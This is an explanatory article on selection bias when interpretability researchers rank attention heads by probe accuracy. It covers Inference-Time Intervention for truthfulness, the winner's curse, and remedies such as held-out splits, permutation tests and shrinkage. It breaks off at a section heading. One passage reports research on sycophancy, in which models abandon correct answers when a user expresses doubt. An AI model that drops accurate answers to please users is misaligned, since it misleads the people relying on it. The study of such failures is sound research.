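# Selection bias when choosing model components by probe accuracy

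## How attention heads are ranked by probe accuracy and the best ones kept

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often select model components by probe accuracy. A language model has hundreds or thousands of components, meaning parts that a researcher can measure or change separately. To find the ones related to a concept such as truthfulness, researchers train a small classifier (a probe) on the activity of each component, check how often each probe labels new examples correctly, and rank the components by that score. They keep only the highest scorers for the next stage, which may be an edit to the model or a closer study. This choice introduces selection bias. The selected components can look better than they are, or look important when the model's behaviour hardly depends on them.

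The components being ranked are usually attention heads, which are small units in every layer of a language model. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ranked heads by probe accuracy to make a model's answers more truthful. Other researchers have since copied their method many times.

### Heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

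In each layer, attention heads gather information from other positions in the text and add it at the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose individual units are called neurons, then processes each position separately. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the ITI experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers at each position, while the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

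Write $x_l$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $z_{l,h}$ for the 128 numbers that head $h$ of that layer produces. A matrix $Q_{l,h}$ converts those 128 numbers to the full width of the stream. With the MLP left out, a layer with $H$ heads does this:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{l,h}\, z_{l,h}$$

Descriptions of transformers often stack the vectors of all the heads and multiply once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to summing a separate term for each head. The sum is more useful here because a researcher can measure, shift or delete one head's term without changing the other heads in that layer. Later layers, however, receive only the total, so heads with separate terms need not have separate functions.

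### Reading a component and changing it

The linear probe comes from work on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each layer, and compared the error rates. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, an image model, the probe's error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They plotted the error for all the layers and discarded none.

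A linear probe predicts a yes-or-no label from an attention head. It multiplies each of the head's 128 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Its probe accuracy is the share of examples outside the training set that it labels correctly. If that accuracy is clearly better than guessing, the label is decodable from the head, meaning that a simple classifier can extract it. Probe accuracy does not show whether the model's later layers also extract it.

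Measuring a component's causal effect, the change it makes to the model's output, requires intervening on the model. Steering adds a vector to the component's activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Ablation removes the component's contribution. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces a head's activation with the one the same head produced on a different prompt. The survey classifies probing separately, among the methods that build an extra model to study the original one.

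### Accuracy maps of heads before ITI

Ranking heads by probe accuracy is older than ITI. In *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) took seven pre-trained models with between 48 and 384 heads and fitted a classifier to every head for each of ten sentence properties. These included sentence length, syntax tree depth, the tense of the main verb, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They drew a heat map for each model and property, with one row per layer, and the most accurate heads appeared in different places for different properties. Heads that did well on length or tree depth tended to be in lower layers, while those that detected swapped words were in higher ones.

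They then sorted all the heads by accuracy on a validation set, so the test data did not affect the choice. They kept as many of the top heads as one layer contains and joined their outputs into a single vector for the sentence. In the smaller BERT model, this was 12 of the 144 heads. A classifier on the joined vector predicted sentence length with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the best whole layer and 58.0% for the last layer. In identifying which word a sentence contains, accuracy was 73.1% for the joined heads and 25.2% for the best layer.

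Jo and Myaeng assumed that a head scores higher the more of the relevant information it "stores". This was a safe assumption for their purpose, because they wanted a vector from which a classifier could read a property, and they ranked heads by how well a classifier could do that. ITI uses the same ranking to choose which heads' activations to shift.

### Inference-time intervention step by step

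Li and colleagues wanted to close a gap between the information about truth in LLaMA-7B's activations and the answers the model gives, by editing the activations while it writes. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions built to draw out common human misconceptions, a probe's accuracy at telling true answers from false ones was about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model produced true answers.

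The benchmark has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Pairing each answer with its question gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. Li and colleagues ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's vector $z_{l,h}$ at the last token, after the model had processed the whole answer. Because the answers come from the benchmark, the labels describe the model's input, not its behavior.

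Next they randomly split the pairs 4 to 1, into about 4,700 for training and 1,200 for validation. They trained one probe for each of the 1,024 heads on the training set and measured its accuracy on the validation set. Many heads did no better than chance. The paper treats 50% as chance, but a probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%, because the data has more false answers than true ones. A minority of heads, mostly in the early to middle layers, did much better. The best was the 18th head of the 14th layer, at 83.3%.

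The method uses top-K selection, which ranks the heads by that validation accuracy, targets the top $K$, and leaves the rest alone.

For each chosen head the method needs a direction in which to push. One candidate is the probe's own weight vector. Another is the line from the average activation on false answers to the average activation on true ones, known as the mass mean shift, and this worked better in their tests. Call the direction $\theta_{l,h}$, and let $\sigma_{l,h}$ be the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The edited layer is then

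$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{l,h}\left(z_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}\right)$$

with $\theta_{l,h}$ set to zero for every head outside the top $K$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, in standard deviations. The model applies the same shift at each new token until the answer is complete. Since the added term does not depend on the text, it comes to one constant vector per layer, and a developer can write it into the model's bias terms once and for all.

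Li and colleagues say they have no theory behind the values of $K$ and $\alpha$. They tried a grid of values, using 5% of the questions for training and another 5% for validation, 81 questions in all, and chose $K=48$ and $\alpha=15$. The edit therefore changes fewer than 5% of the heads, but it shifts each one by 15 of its own standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

The main score is true\*informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models classify each answer, one for truth and one for informativeness, and the score is the product of the two rates. A model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score perfectly on truth alone, and strong steering does push LLaMA-7B towards that reply. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls these figures truthfulness, but they are true\*informative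 scores. On Vicuna, also trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Plain LLaMA-7B gained less, rising from 30.5% to 43.5% with only 5% of the questions used for training. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt, without ITI, gave a score of 49.5%.

In the Alpaca and Vicuna experiments, Li and colleagues picked heads and directions using one half of the questions and graded answers to the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement therefore extends to new questions of this kind. They also applied the same edit to three other question sets, where multiple-choice accuracy rose by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points.

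### What the selection was compared with

To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Li and colleagues tried two alternatives on LLaMA-7B. The first edits all the heads. The second, which they call point-wise selection, ignores the boundaries between heads. It trains a single probe on the joined outputs of all 1,024 heads, ranks the individual numbers by the size of their weight in that probe, and edits as many of the top-ranked numbers as $K$ heads contain. They searched for the best edit strength in each case.

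| Where the edit applies | Best α | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | Shift in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
| Point-wise selection | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |
| Head-wise selection (top K) | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The last column, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's next-token predictions move from those of the unedited model. Head-wise selection has the highest combined score, although point-wise selection produced more true answers (55.3% against 45.1%). Dividing the combined score by the truth rate gives about 94% informative answers for head-wise selection and about 71% for point-wise selection, so the advantage of head-wise selection was a gentler edit.

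The joined probe in this experiment reached 84.4% accuracy, barely more than the 83.3% of the best single head. This small gap is equally consistent with the best head holding nearly all the information about truth in these activations and with many heads holding overlapping copies of the same information. In the second case, the top-ranked heads are less special than they look.

The arm that edits all heads differs from the top-K arm in both how many heads it edits and which ones. Editing a thousand heads together does damage at a much lower strength, and the best $\alpha$ for that arm is only 5. The table therefore supports editing few heads, but it cannot show that these particular heads are the right ones, because no arm edits an equal number of heads drawn at random. Li and colleagues did test random directions, which left the score almost unchanged at 31.2%. This shows that the direction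 matters, but it doesn't test the choice of heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later ran the test with random heads.

### Limiting an edit, locating a concept, choosing what to study

How much the hole matters depends on what the ranking is for.

If the aim is only to limit an edit to a few places, ranking heads by probe accuracy is convenient and takes little computing. Running each example through the model once gives the activations of every head, and fitting a thousand small classifiers is quick. The alternative is to try an edit at each candidate site and grade the results. In *IDEEA*, a recent steering method, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the top heads by held-out probe accuracy. They sensibly argue that where a probe does no better than chance, the difference between the two average activations is mostly noise, and adding it harms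 the model without moving it towards the concept. They also report that training and validation accuracies agree closely, and conclude that probe accuracy is a reliable signal for choosing heads. This agreement shows that the probes generalise, but not that the heads they pick are the best places to steer. The ranking may still be good enough for a practitioner if the steered model gives better answers on new questions with tolerable side effects, even if another set of heads would have done equally well.

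Claiming that truthfulness or some other concept is localised in certain heads also implies that it is absent from the other heads or much weaker there, so the ranking must be accurate for low-ranked heads as well as high-ranked ones. Li and colleagues are careful about this for most of their paper, where they call head-wise selection a heuristic and do not claim to understand the mechanism. Their conclusion goes a little further and describes a subset of heads that seems to play "an outsized role".

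Researchers can also use the ranking to choose which heads to study next. They can't examine a thousand heads by hand, so they look closely at the top few dozen. A mistake in the ranking is hard to notice because nobody examines the heads that would reveal it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these uses. It studies a failure in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user expresses doubt. The researchers trained a probe on every head of two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. They concluded that the behaviour is localised to a small subset of middle-layer heads. They also compared the attention of Gemma's 32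 highest-ranked heads with that of its 32 lowest, and found that the top group concentrates on the later part of the dialogue, where the user objects and the model gives in.

The fall in abandoned answers holds however the heads were chosen, but the other two findings depend on the ranking. A head that attends to an apologetic second answer makes it easy for a probe to tell that the model apologised, so the attention pattern may explain the high probe score but reveal little about what causes the behaviour. The paper also gives reason for caution in treating probe scores as a measure of influence. In Gemma, a probe on the whole residual stream at layer 15 reached 99.6% accuracy, yet steering the residual stream left the rate of abandoned answers at 41.2%, slightly worse than with no steering. Genadi and colleagues acknowledge this gap between probe accuracy and steering effect for MLP layers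 and the residual stream, but still trust the ranking among heads.

### The same step for layers, neurons and learned features

Researchers also rank layers by probe performance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over all 32 layers of a model that picks the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC. This measure replaces accuracy in the ranking and is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one. The sweep determines only where to probe, and the layers to steer are chosen separately. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses probe scores to choose where to steer as well. Its experiments use layer 9, where probes for every subject area are close to their best. Steering at that layer alone had an effect there, but the effect faded within a few layers and did not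 change the model's behaviour. The researchers had to steer a whole range of layers before the effect reached the output.

There are too many neurons for a separate probe on each to be very informative. *H-Neurons* (2025) instead feeds the contributions of all neurons into one sparse linear classifier that predicts whether an answer is a hallucination, and uses the learned weights to select the neurons linked to hallucination. This is similar to the point-wise selection that Li and colleagues tried. Selection also works similarly for features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *MAxBench* (2026) scores every feature by how well its activation separates examples of a concept from other examples, and keeps the top 16.

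### Two errors in the ranking

Two things can go wrong with a ranking of this kind, and they are easy to run together.

Each head's validation accuracy is estimated from a limited number of examples, so it can be too high or too low by chance. Ranking a thousand heads by these estimates and keeping the top few favours heads whose estimates are too high. The top head's validation accuracy therefore tends to overstate how accurate the same probe would be on fresh data, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Some heads near the cut-off may have been kept only by chance.

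Probe accuracy can also be the wrong measure for choosing heads. It measures how well a classifier can predict a label from a head's activations, but steering a model or finding the source of a behaviour requires knowing how the output changes when the head changes. More validation data reduces the winner's curse but doesn't fix this mismatch.

*RealControlBench* (2026), a test suite for steering methods, still runs ITI with 48 heads. Its tasks ask for simple properties of the output, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed phrase, and the matching probes are very easy to train. On the fixed-ending task, the probes for 650 heads classify every validation example correctly, which luck can hardly explain. ITI keeps only 48 of these heads, so the tie-breaking rule determines which ones. Steering those 48 produced the required ending 0.0% of the time. A few newer methods rank heads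 by causal effect instead. *COMPASS* (2026), for example, uses an estimate of how far steering each head would move the output.

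## How choosing the highest scores inflates them

The winner's curse inflates the top probe scores by an amount that is easy to calculate and depends mostly on the size of the validation set.

### The best of many noisy scores

Let $p_h$ be the true accuracy of head $h$, meaning the share of correct labels its probe would give on an unlimited supply of new examples. On $n$ independent validation examples, the measured accuracy is

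$$\hat p_h = p_h + e_h, \qquad \text{with standard error } \sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n}}$$

The error $e_h$ averages zero for any head that a researcher names in advance, but it averages above zero for the head with the highest score, because a large positive error makes a head more likely to score highest. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, give the example of a trial that tests many treatments and takes only the most promising forward. The largest results tend to overstate those treatments' true effects for the same reason.

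In the extreme case, no head carries any information about the label, and every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. Validating on a fifth of the question-answer pairs in the ITI experiments, or about 1,184 pairs, gives each measured accuracy a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. If we treat the 1,024 heads as independent, the best head should therefore score about 50 + 3.25 × 1.45, or 54.7%. With 100 validation examples, the standard error is 5 points, and the best head should score about 66%.

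| Validation examples | Standard error (points) | Expected best of 1,024 heads | Expected average of the top 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 73% | 65% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 66% | 60% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 59% | 56% |
| 1,184 | 1.5 | 55% | 53% |

On fresh data, every one of these heads would fall back to about 50%.

The best head in LLaMA-7B scored 83.3%, which is about 23 standard errors above 50% and too high to be explained by luck. But in a study with 100 validation examples, about 18 of 1,024 uninformative heads would score above 60% by chance, and on a heat map they would look like a small group of specialized heads.

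If some heads do carry a signal, the top score is still too high, but by less. Its error can be no larger than the largest error among all the heads, which averages about 3.8 points at a true accuracy near 80% with 1,184 examples. The top score would be overstated by that much only if all 1,024 heads were equally accurate. In LLaMA-7B, many heads were too close to chance to produce the top score. If ten heads had nearly the same true accuracy at the top, the expected overstatement would be a little under 2 points.

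Every extra variant a researcher tries, such as another token position or another kind of probe, adds candidates. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes an experiment that tried ten types of classifier, with various settings, on gene data, and calls the effect of keeping only the best one "drastic". For heads, the number of candidates matters less than the size of the validation set. Ten times as many candidates would raise the multiplier from 3.25 to only about 3.9, while cutting the validation set to a tenth of its size would more than triple the standard error.

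### Grouped answers, related heads and unequal classes

The calculation assumes independent examples, independent heads and evenly balanced labels. The ITI data meet none of these conditions.

TruthfulQA has about seven reference answers per question, and many of them are different wordings of the same claim. A probe that labels one wording correctly will probably label the others correctly, so 1,184 pairs carry less information than 1,184 independent examples would. For a pessimistic bound, suppose the validation set held every answer to 163 questions, and each probe got all the answers to a question right or all of them wrong. The set would then be equivalent to only 163 independent examples, and the best uninformative head would reach about 63%, which is well above 55% but far below 83.3%.

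Grouping causes another problem when researchers split the data by pair, as Li and colleagues did for their map of head accuracies. One wording of an answer can land in the training set and another in the validation set. A probe can then score well by matching near-copies, which may raise the accuracy of many heads at once. Researchers can address this by keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, but not by correcting for the choice of the maximum.

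Correlated errors, however, reduce the inflation. All the probes are scored on the same validation examples, and heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so their probes often make the same mistakes. This leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score among a thousand heads, which lowers the expected maximum.

Unequal class sizes move chance accuracy away from 50%. In the ITI data, a probe that always predicts "false" is right about 56% of the time. If uninformative probes tend to predict "false", the best of them could reach up to about 61%. Averaging the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false answers returns chance accuracy to 50%.

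None of this makes luck a plausible explanation for the best ITI head's score. But it does mean that the formula gives only a rough benchmark for a study whose best heads score 60% or 65%, so such a study needs a benchmark computed from its own data.

### How often the ranking is wrong

Top-K selection depends on the order of the scores, which can be unreliable even when every head at the top is truly informative. For example, if two heads have true accuracies of 80% and 82%, and each is measured on 100 examples with independent errors, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points, almost three times the true difference. The worse head scores higher about a third of the time. With 1,184 examples this still happens about one time in nine, and reducing it to one in twenty takes about 2,100 examples.

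Testing both heads on the same examples helps, because examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If the two heads disagree on only 10% of the examples, a test on 100 examples ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Some misordering is harmless. If the aim is to steer 48 heads, replacing a head whose probe is 80% accurate with one whose probe is 82% accurate probably changes little. Misordering matters more when a researcher names particular heads or describes where they lie in the model, because another sample might change which heads are near the cut-off.

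A simple check is to resample the examples with replacement (a bootstrap), repeat the whole selection, and see how much the chosen sets overlap. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 48 heads that share 32 have an index of 32/64, or 0.5.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied this check to circuits, which are sets of connections that researchers select by estimated causal effect. They reran the selection on 100 resampled datasets and separately varied the prompts and the method's settings. The chosen circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. In GPT-2 small, even exact measurements of a connection's effect differed widely from one input to the next. Scores based on causal effect are therefore still noisy,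 although they may measure something more relevant.

### Earlier encounters in genetics and brain imaging

Geneticists had the same problem two decades before ITI. They wanted to classify tumours from the activity of thousands of genes, measured in a few dozen tissue samples, and some published classifiers seemed to make almost no errors with only two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced much of this success to researchers choosing the genes using all the samples before running cross-validation. Cross-validation uses each sample in turn as test data, so the researchers had already used the test samples to choose the genes.

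On a colon cancer dataset with 62 samples and 2,000 genes, the faulty method gave a three-gene classifier an error rate of 6.5%. The rate was about 15% when Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection inside every round of cross-validation. They then shuffled the labels so that the genes held no information about them. The faulty method still gave an error rate of about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128, while the corrected method gave between 40% and 45%.

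Later work on gene selection separated this severe bias from a milder one. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* treats both as information leaking between training and validation. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* explains that in the milder form, researchers build candidate gene sets using only the training samples, but use the validation samples to pick the best set. Ranking heads by validation accuracy and then quoting the top score introduces the milder bias, because the validation examples, though not used to train the probes, are used both to choose the top head and to report its score.

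Brain imaging has an even closer parallel to the search for special heads. A scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to something and study those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how using the same data for both steps, known as circular analysis or double dipping, can mislead. They selected voxels using all the runs of an experiment, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even runs. The classifier seemed to tell which of two tasks a person was doing with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers.

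The split into odd and even runs was sound, but it came after selection had already favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two halves. When independent data were used for selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the task could no longer be decoded either, but the category of object a person was looking at still could be, with about 75% accuracy. The flawed analysis had therefore given similar scores to a real effect and one that did not exist.

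Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. The distortion could be small or affect only a side result, so they did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong. But they noted that circularity is "the error that beautifies results", which makes it attractive to authors and reviewers.

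Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Because both measurements are unreliable, they estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a measured correlation of no more than about 0.74. They asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had computed the correlations, and got details for 53. In 28 of these papers, the researchers had picked voxels for their high correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

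To show how little an average of selected correlations means, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. They kept only the instruments whose correlations passed a high threshold and got an average correlation of −0.87.

They distinguished this error from the problem of multiple comparisons, in which many tests produce some false positives. A strict threshold can control false positives, but the effects that pass it will still be overestimated. Similarly, correcting for 1,024 tests may establish that a head beats chance, but it doesn't make the head's measured accuracy a fair estimate.

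Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The same two factors combine to inflate probe scores, because a small validation set makes the errors large and keeping a few dozen heads out of a thousand selects the most extreme scores.

### A dead salmon in the network

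The best-known warning about false positives also comes from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to respond. This happened because the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) looked for similar results in neural networks. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Probes on its layers still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, even under cross-validation.

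A probe's accuracy on a random network can come from real information in the activations rather than from the winner's curse. A random network scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which patterns go with praise. A larger validation set won't make that information disappear, but its presence doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

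Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a probe's result with results from randomised versions of the same network. Let $T$ be the result for the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the results for $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

The test used 20 random networks. On sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, another language model, and its final layers beat the random versions.

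With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails the test at the 5% threshold if even one random network matches the real one. This leaves no room to correct for testing several layers. A standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would need at least 239 random networks for BERT's 12 layers. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers learned nothing about sentiment, though it is still good evidence that "better than guessing" is too low a bar.

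Méloux and colleagues note that the same formula works with shuffled labels in place of random weights. Shuffling the labels breaks any link between activations and labels, so the resulting scores show how well a probe can do by chance. The link between the words and the labels remains when the weights are randomised, which makes it possible to measure how much of the score depends on what the model learned in training. A head might easily pass the test with shuffled labels and still fail the one with random weights.

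### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a third set of examples. The researcher trains probes on one part of the data, ranks the heads on another, and measures the chosen heads on a third part that played no role in the choice. The chance errors that raised their scores on the second part do not carry over to the third, so the new scores are fair estimates. But this leaves less data for each step. A researcher who divides 300 labelled examples equally has only 100 for training the probes, and each final score has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The third set also does not improve the choice of heads, so the ranking may still have picked the wrong ones.

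Nested cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. Ambroise and McLachlan used this correction, repeating the whole selection inside each round. For 1,024 heads and ten rounds, it requires training about 10,000 small probes, or several times that if each round uses its own cross-validation to rank the heads. This is feasible because the language model has to process each example only once. But each round may choose different heads. In the gene data, Ambroise and McLachlan expected the set chosen in a round to share at most a few genes with the set chosen from all the training samples. The resulting accuracy therefore describes the selection procedure, not any particular list of heads. For a localisation claim, the overlap between the heads chosen in different rounds may be more informative than the accuracy.

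A permutation test on the maximum gives a benchmark fitted to the data, which the rough formula cannot do. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains all the probes, records the best accuracy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling leaves the activations and class sizes unchanged, so the test allows for related heads and unequal classes. Shuffling only among the answers to each question also preserves each question's mix of labels. Any head whose accuracy on the real labels beats 95% of the shuffled maxima has passed a test that accounts for the search across heads.

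This takes about a million probe fits for a model with 1,024 heads, and it is hard to pass in small studies. With 100 validation examples, independent heads and balanced labels, a head needs about 70% accuracy to pass. A head with a true accuracy of 65% would pass only about one time in six. A head that passes still has an inflated score and may be no better than its neighbours.

Shrinkage corrects the scores themselves by pulling each one towards the average. If the true accuracies vary across heads with variance $\tau^2$ and the measurement error has variance $s^2$, the adjusted score is

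$$\tilde p_h = \bar p + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\hat p_h - \bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all heads. Suppose the measured scores average 55% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the standard error is 5 points. Then $\tau^2$ is 36 − 25 = 11, and the formula keeps about 31% of each head's distance from the average. A head that scored 70% comes down to just under 60%. If the same heads had been measured on 1,184 examples, a score of 70% would come down only to about 68%.

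Shrinkage needs no extra data and little computing, but it assumes that true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. If a few heads are excellent and the rest are at chance, the formula lowers the estimates for the excellent ones too much. When every head has the same measurement error, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking.

Inference conditional on selection uses all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its value, then corrects the uncertainty for the selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review these methods in *Inference conditional on selection*. In one of their simulations, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had any signal, and 89% of the time when the signal was strong. Widening the 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction worked on average, but it worked worst when the wrong candidate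 had won, and the intervals then contained the true value only 81% of the time.

The conditional method models the winner's score given that it won. The winner had to beat the runner-up, so its score follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. The cut-off has little effect unless the runner-up is close, in which case the data provide little information about how good the winner really is. For a best head at 83.3% with a standard error of 1.08 points and a hypothetical runner-up at 83.0%, the ordinary 90% interval runs from 81.5% to 85.1%, and the conditional one from about 71.5% to 84.6%. If the runner-up were at 80% instead, the lower end of the conditional interval would rise back to about 81.5%.

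With a thousand heads, the top scores are likely to be close, so this method will often give very wide intervals. The simple version also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which they aren't when all the probes share a validation set. Neufeld and colleagues point out that sample splitting needs no special formulas and works even if the researcher chose by eye. A third data split is probably the better choice for most probe studies, where new labelled examples are fairly cheap.

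### Why the ITI truthfulness scores are less exposed

Li and colleagues identified the best head using the same validation examples that gave its 83.3% accuracy, so the winner's curse may inflate that figure, though probably by no more than a few points. They did not select the single probe on all the heads together, which scored 84.4%, from a thousand candidates. Its real advantage over the best head is therefore likely to be larger than the 1.1 points they measured.

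The steered model's truthfulness scores are better protected from this inflation, because Li and colleagues tested the model on the half of the questions they had not used to choose heads and directions. They ranked the heads on a validation set drawn only from the other half, according to an appendix, and then swapped the halves. There is no reason to expect heads that scored well by luck on the validation set to be lucky again on new questions. The truthfulness score also depends on the answers the model writes, not on how well a probe labels existing answers. If noise put some poor heads in the top 48, that should make the steered model perform worse.

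Some selection bias remains from the choice of settings. Li and colleagues used 81 questions to choose the number of heads and the strength of the edit, then reported scores on all 817, so about a tenth of the test questions had influenced the method. For their comparisons on LLaMA-7B, they also searched for the best strength separately for each method. These searches covered far fewer options than the 1,024 heads, and the options were closely related. They might add a percentage point or two to the scores, but they can't explain Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%.

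Smaller differences are less reliable. Over five runs, the combined score for the steered LLaMA-7B had a standard deviation of 0.0495, which probably means about 5 percentage points. Choosing whole heads beat choosing individual numbers by only 3.1 points.

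## What a probe score measures and what it omits

Unlimited labelled examples would remove the winner's curse and rank the heads correctly by probe accuracy. Even then, the ranking could be a poor guide to which heads matter, because probe accuracy and causal effect depend on different parts of the model.

### Formulas for accuracy and effect

Take a yes-or-no label whose two classes are equally common. Suppose a head's activations follow a normal distribution in each class, with different means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the classes, in standard deviations, is

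$$d = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1-\mu_0)}$$

Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance, and *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) uses it to measure how well a linear classifier can separate two classes. The best linear classifier projects every activation onto a single line and puts its cut-off halfway between the two means. Along that line the classes form two bell curves $d$ standard deviations apart, so the classifier gets an example wrong only if it strays more than $d/2$ towards the other class. This gives

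$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. *Sparse Functional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2020) states the same result as an error rate of $1-\Phi(d/2)$. A distance of 1 gives 69% accuracy, 2 gives 84% and 4 gives 98%. If these assumptions held for LLaMA-7B, its best head, at 83.3%, would have a $d$ of about 1.9.

This formula depends only on the head's own activations. The same is true of a probe's performance on new data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) predicts a probe's AUROC on another task from the probe's direction and two moments (summary statistics) of the activations on that task.

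The effect of steering the head depends on what later layers do. Let $F$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the log-odds of a true answer over a false one. Let $g$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to the residual stream at the point where the head adds its output, so each entry of $g$ is the rate at which $F$ rises as that entry of the stream rises. ITI shifts the head's output by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\theta$ now has length one, and the matrix $Q$ (often written $W_O$) carries the shift into the stream. To a first approximation, the output changes by

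$$\Delta F \approx \alpha\,\sigma\; g^\top Q\,\theta$$

The formula for accuracy contains neither $g$ nor $Q$. Setting a head's $Q$ to zero would disconnect the head from the rest of the model without changing its probe's accuracy. *COMPASS*, which scores heads with a simplified version of this product, similarly points out that every head has a direction between two average activations, whether or not a shift along it changes the output.

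The approximation is reliable only for small shifts. An appendix to *RealControlBench* shows that the error is at most proportional to the square of the shift. Increasing the shift from one standard deviation to the 15 that Li and colleagues used multiplies the predicted effect by 15 and the error bound by 225. The formula may therefore be far off at ITI's usual strength, but the exact effect still depends on later layers, which the probe does not measure.

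Accuracy and effect could still go together in a trained model, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### A model with three heads

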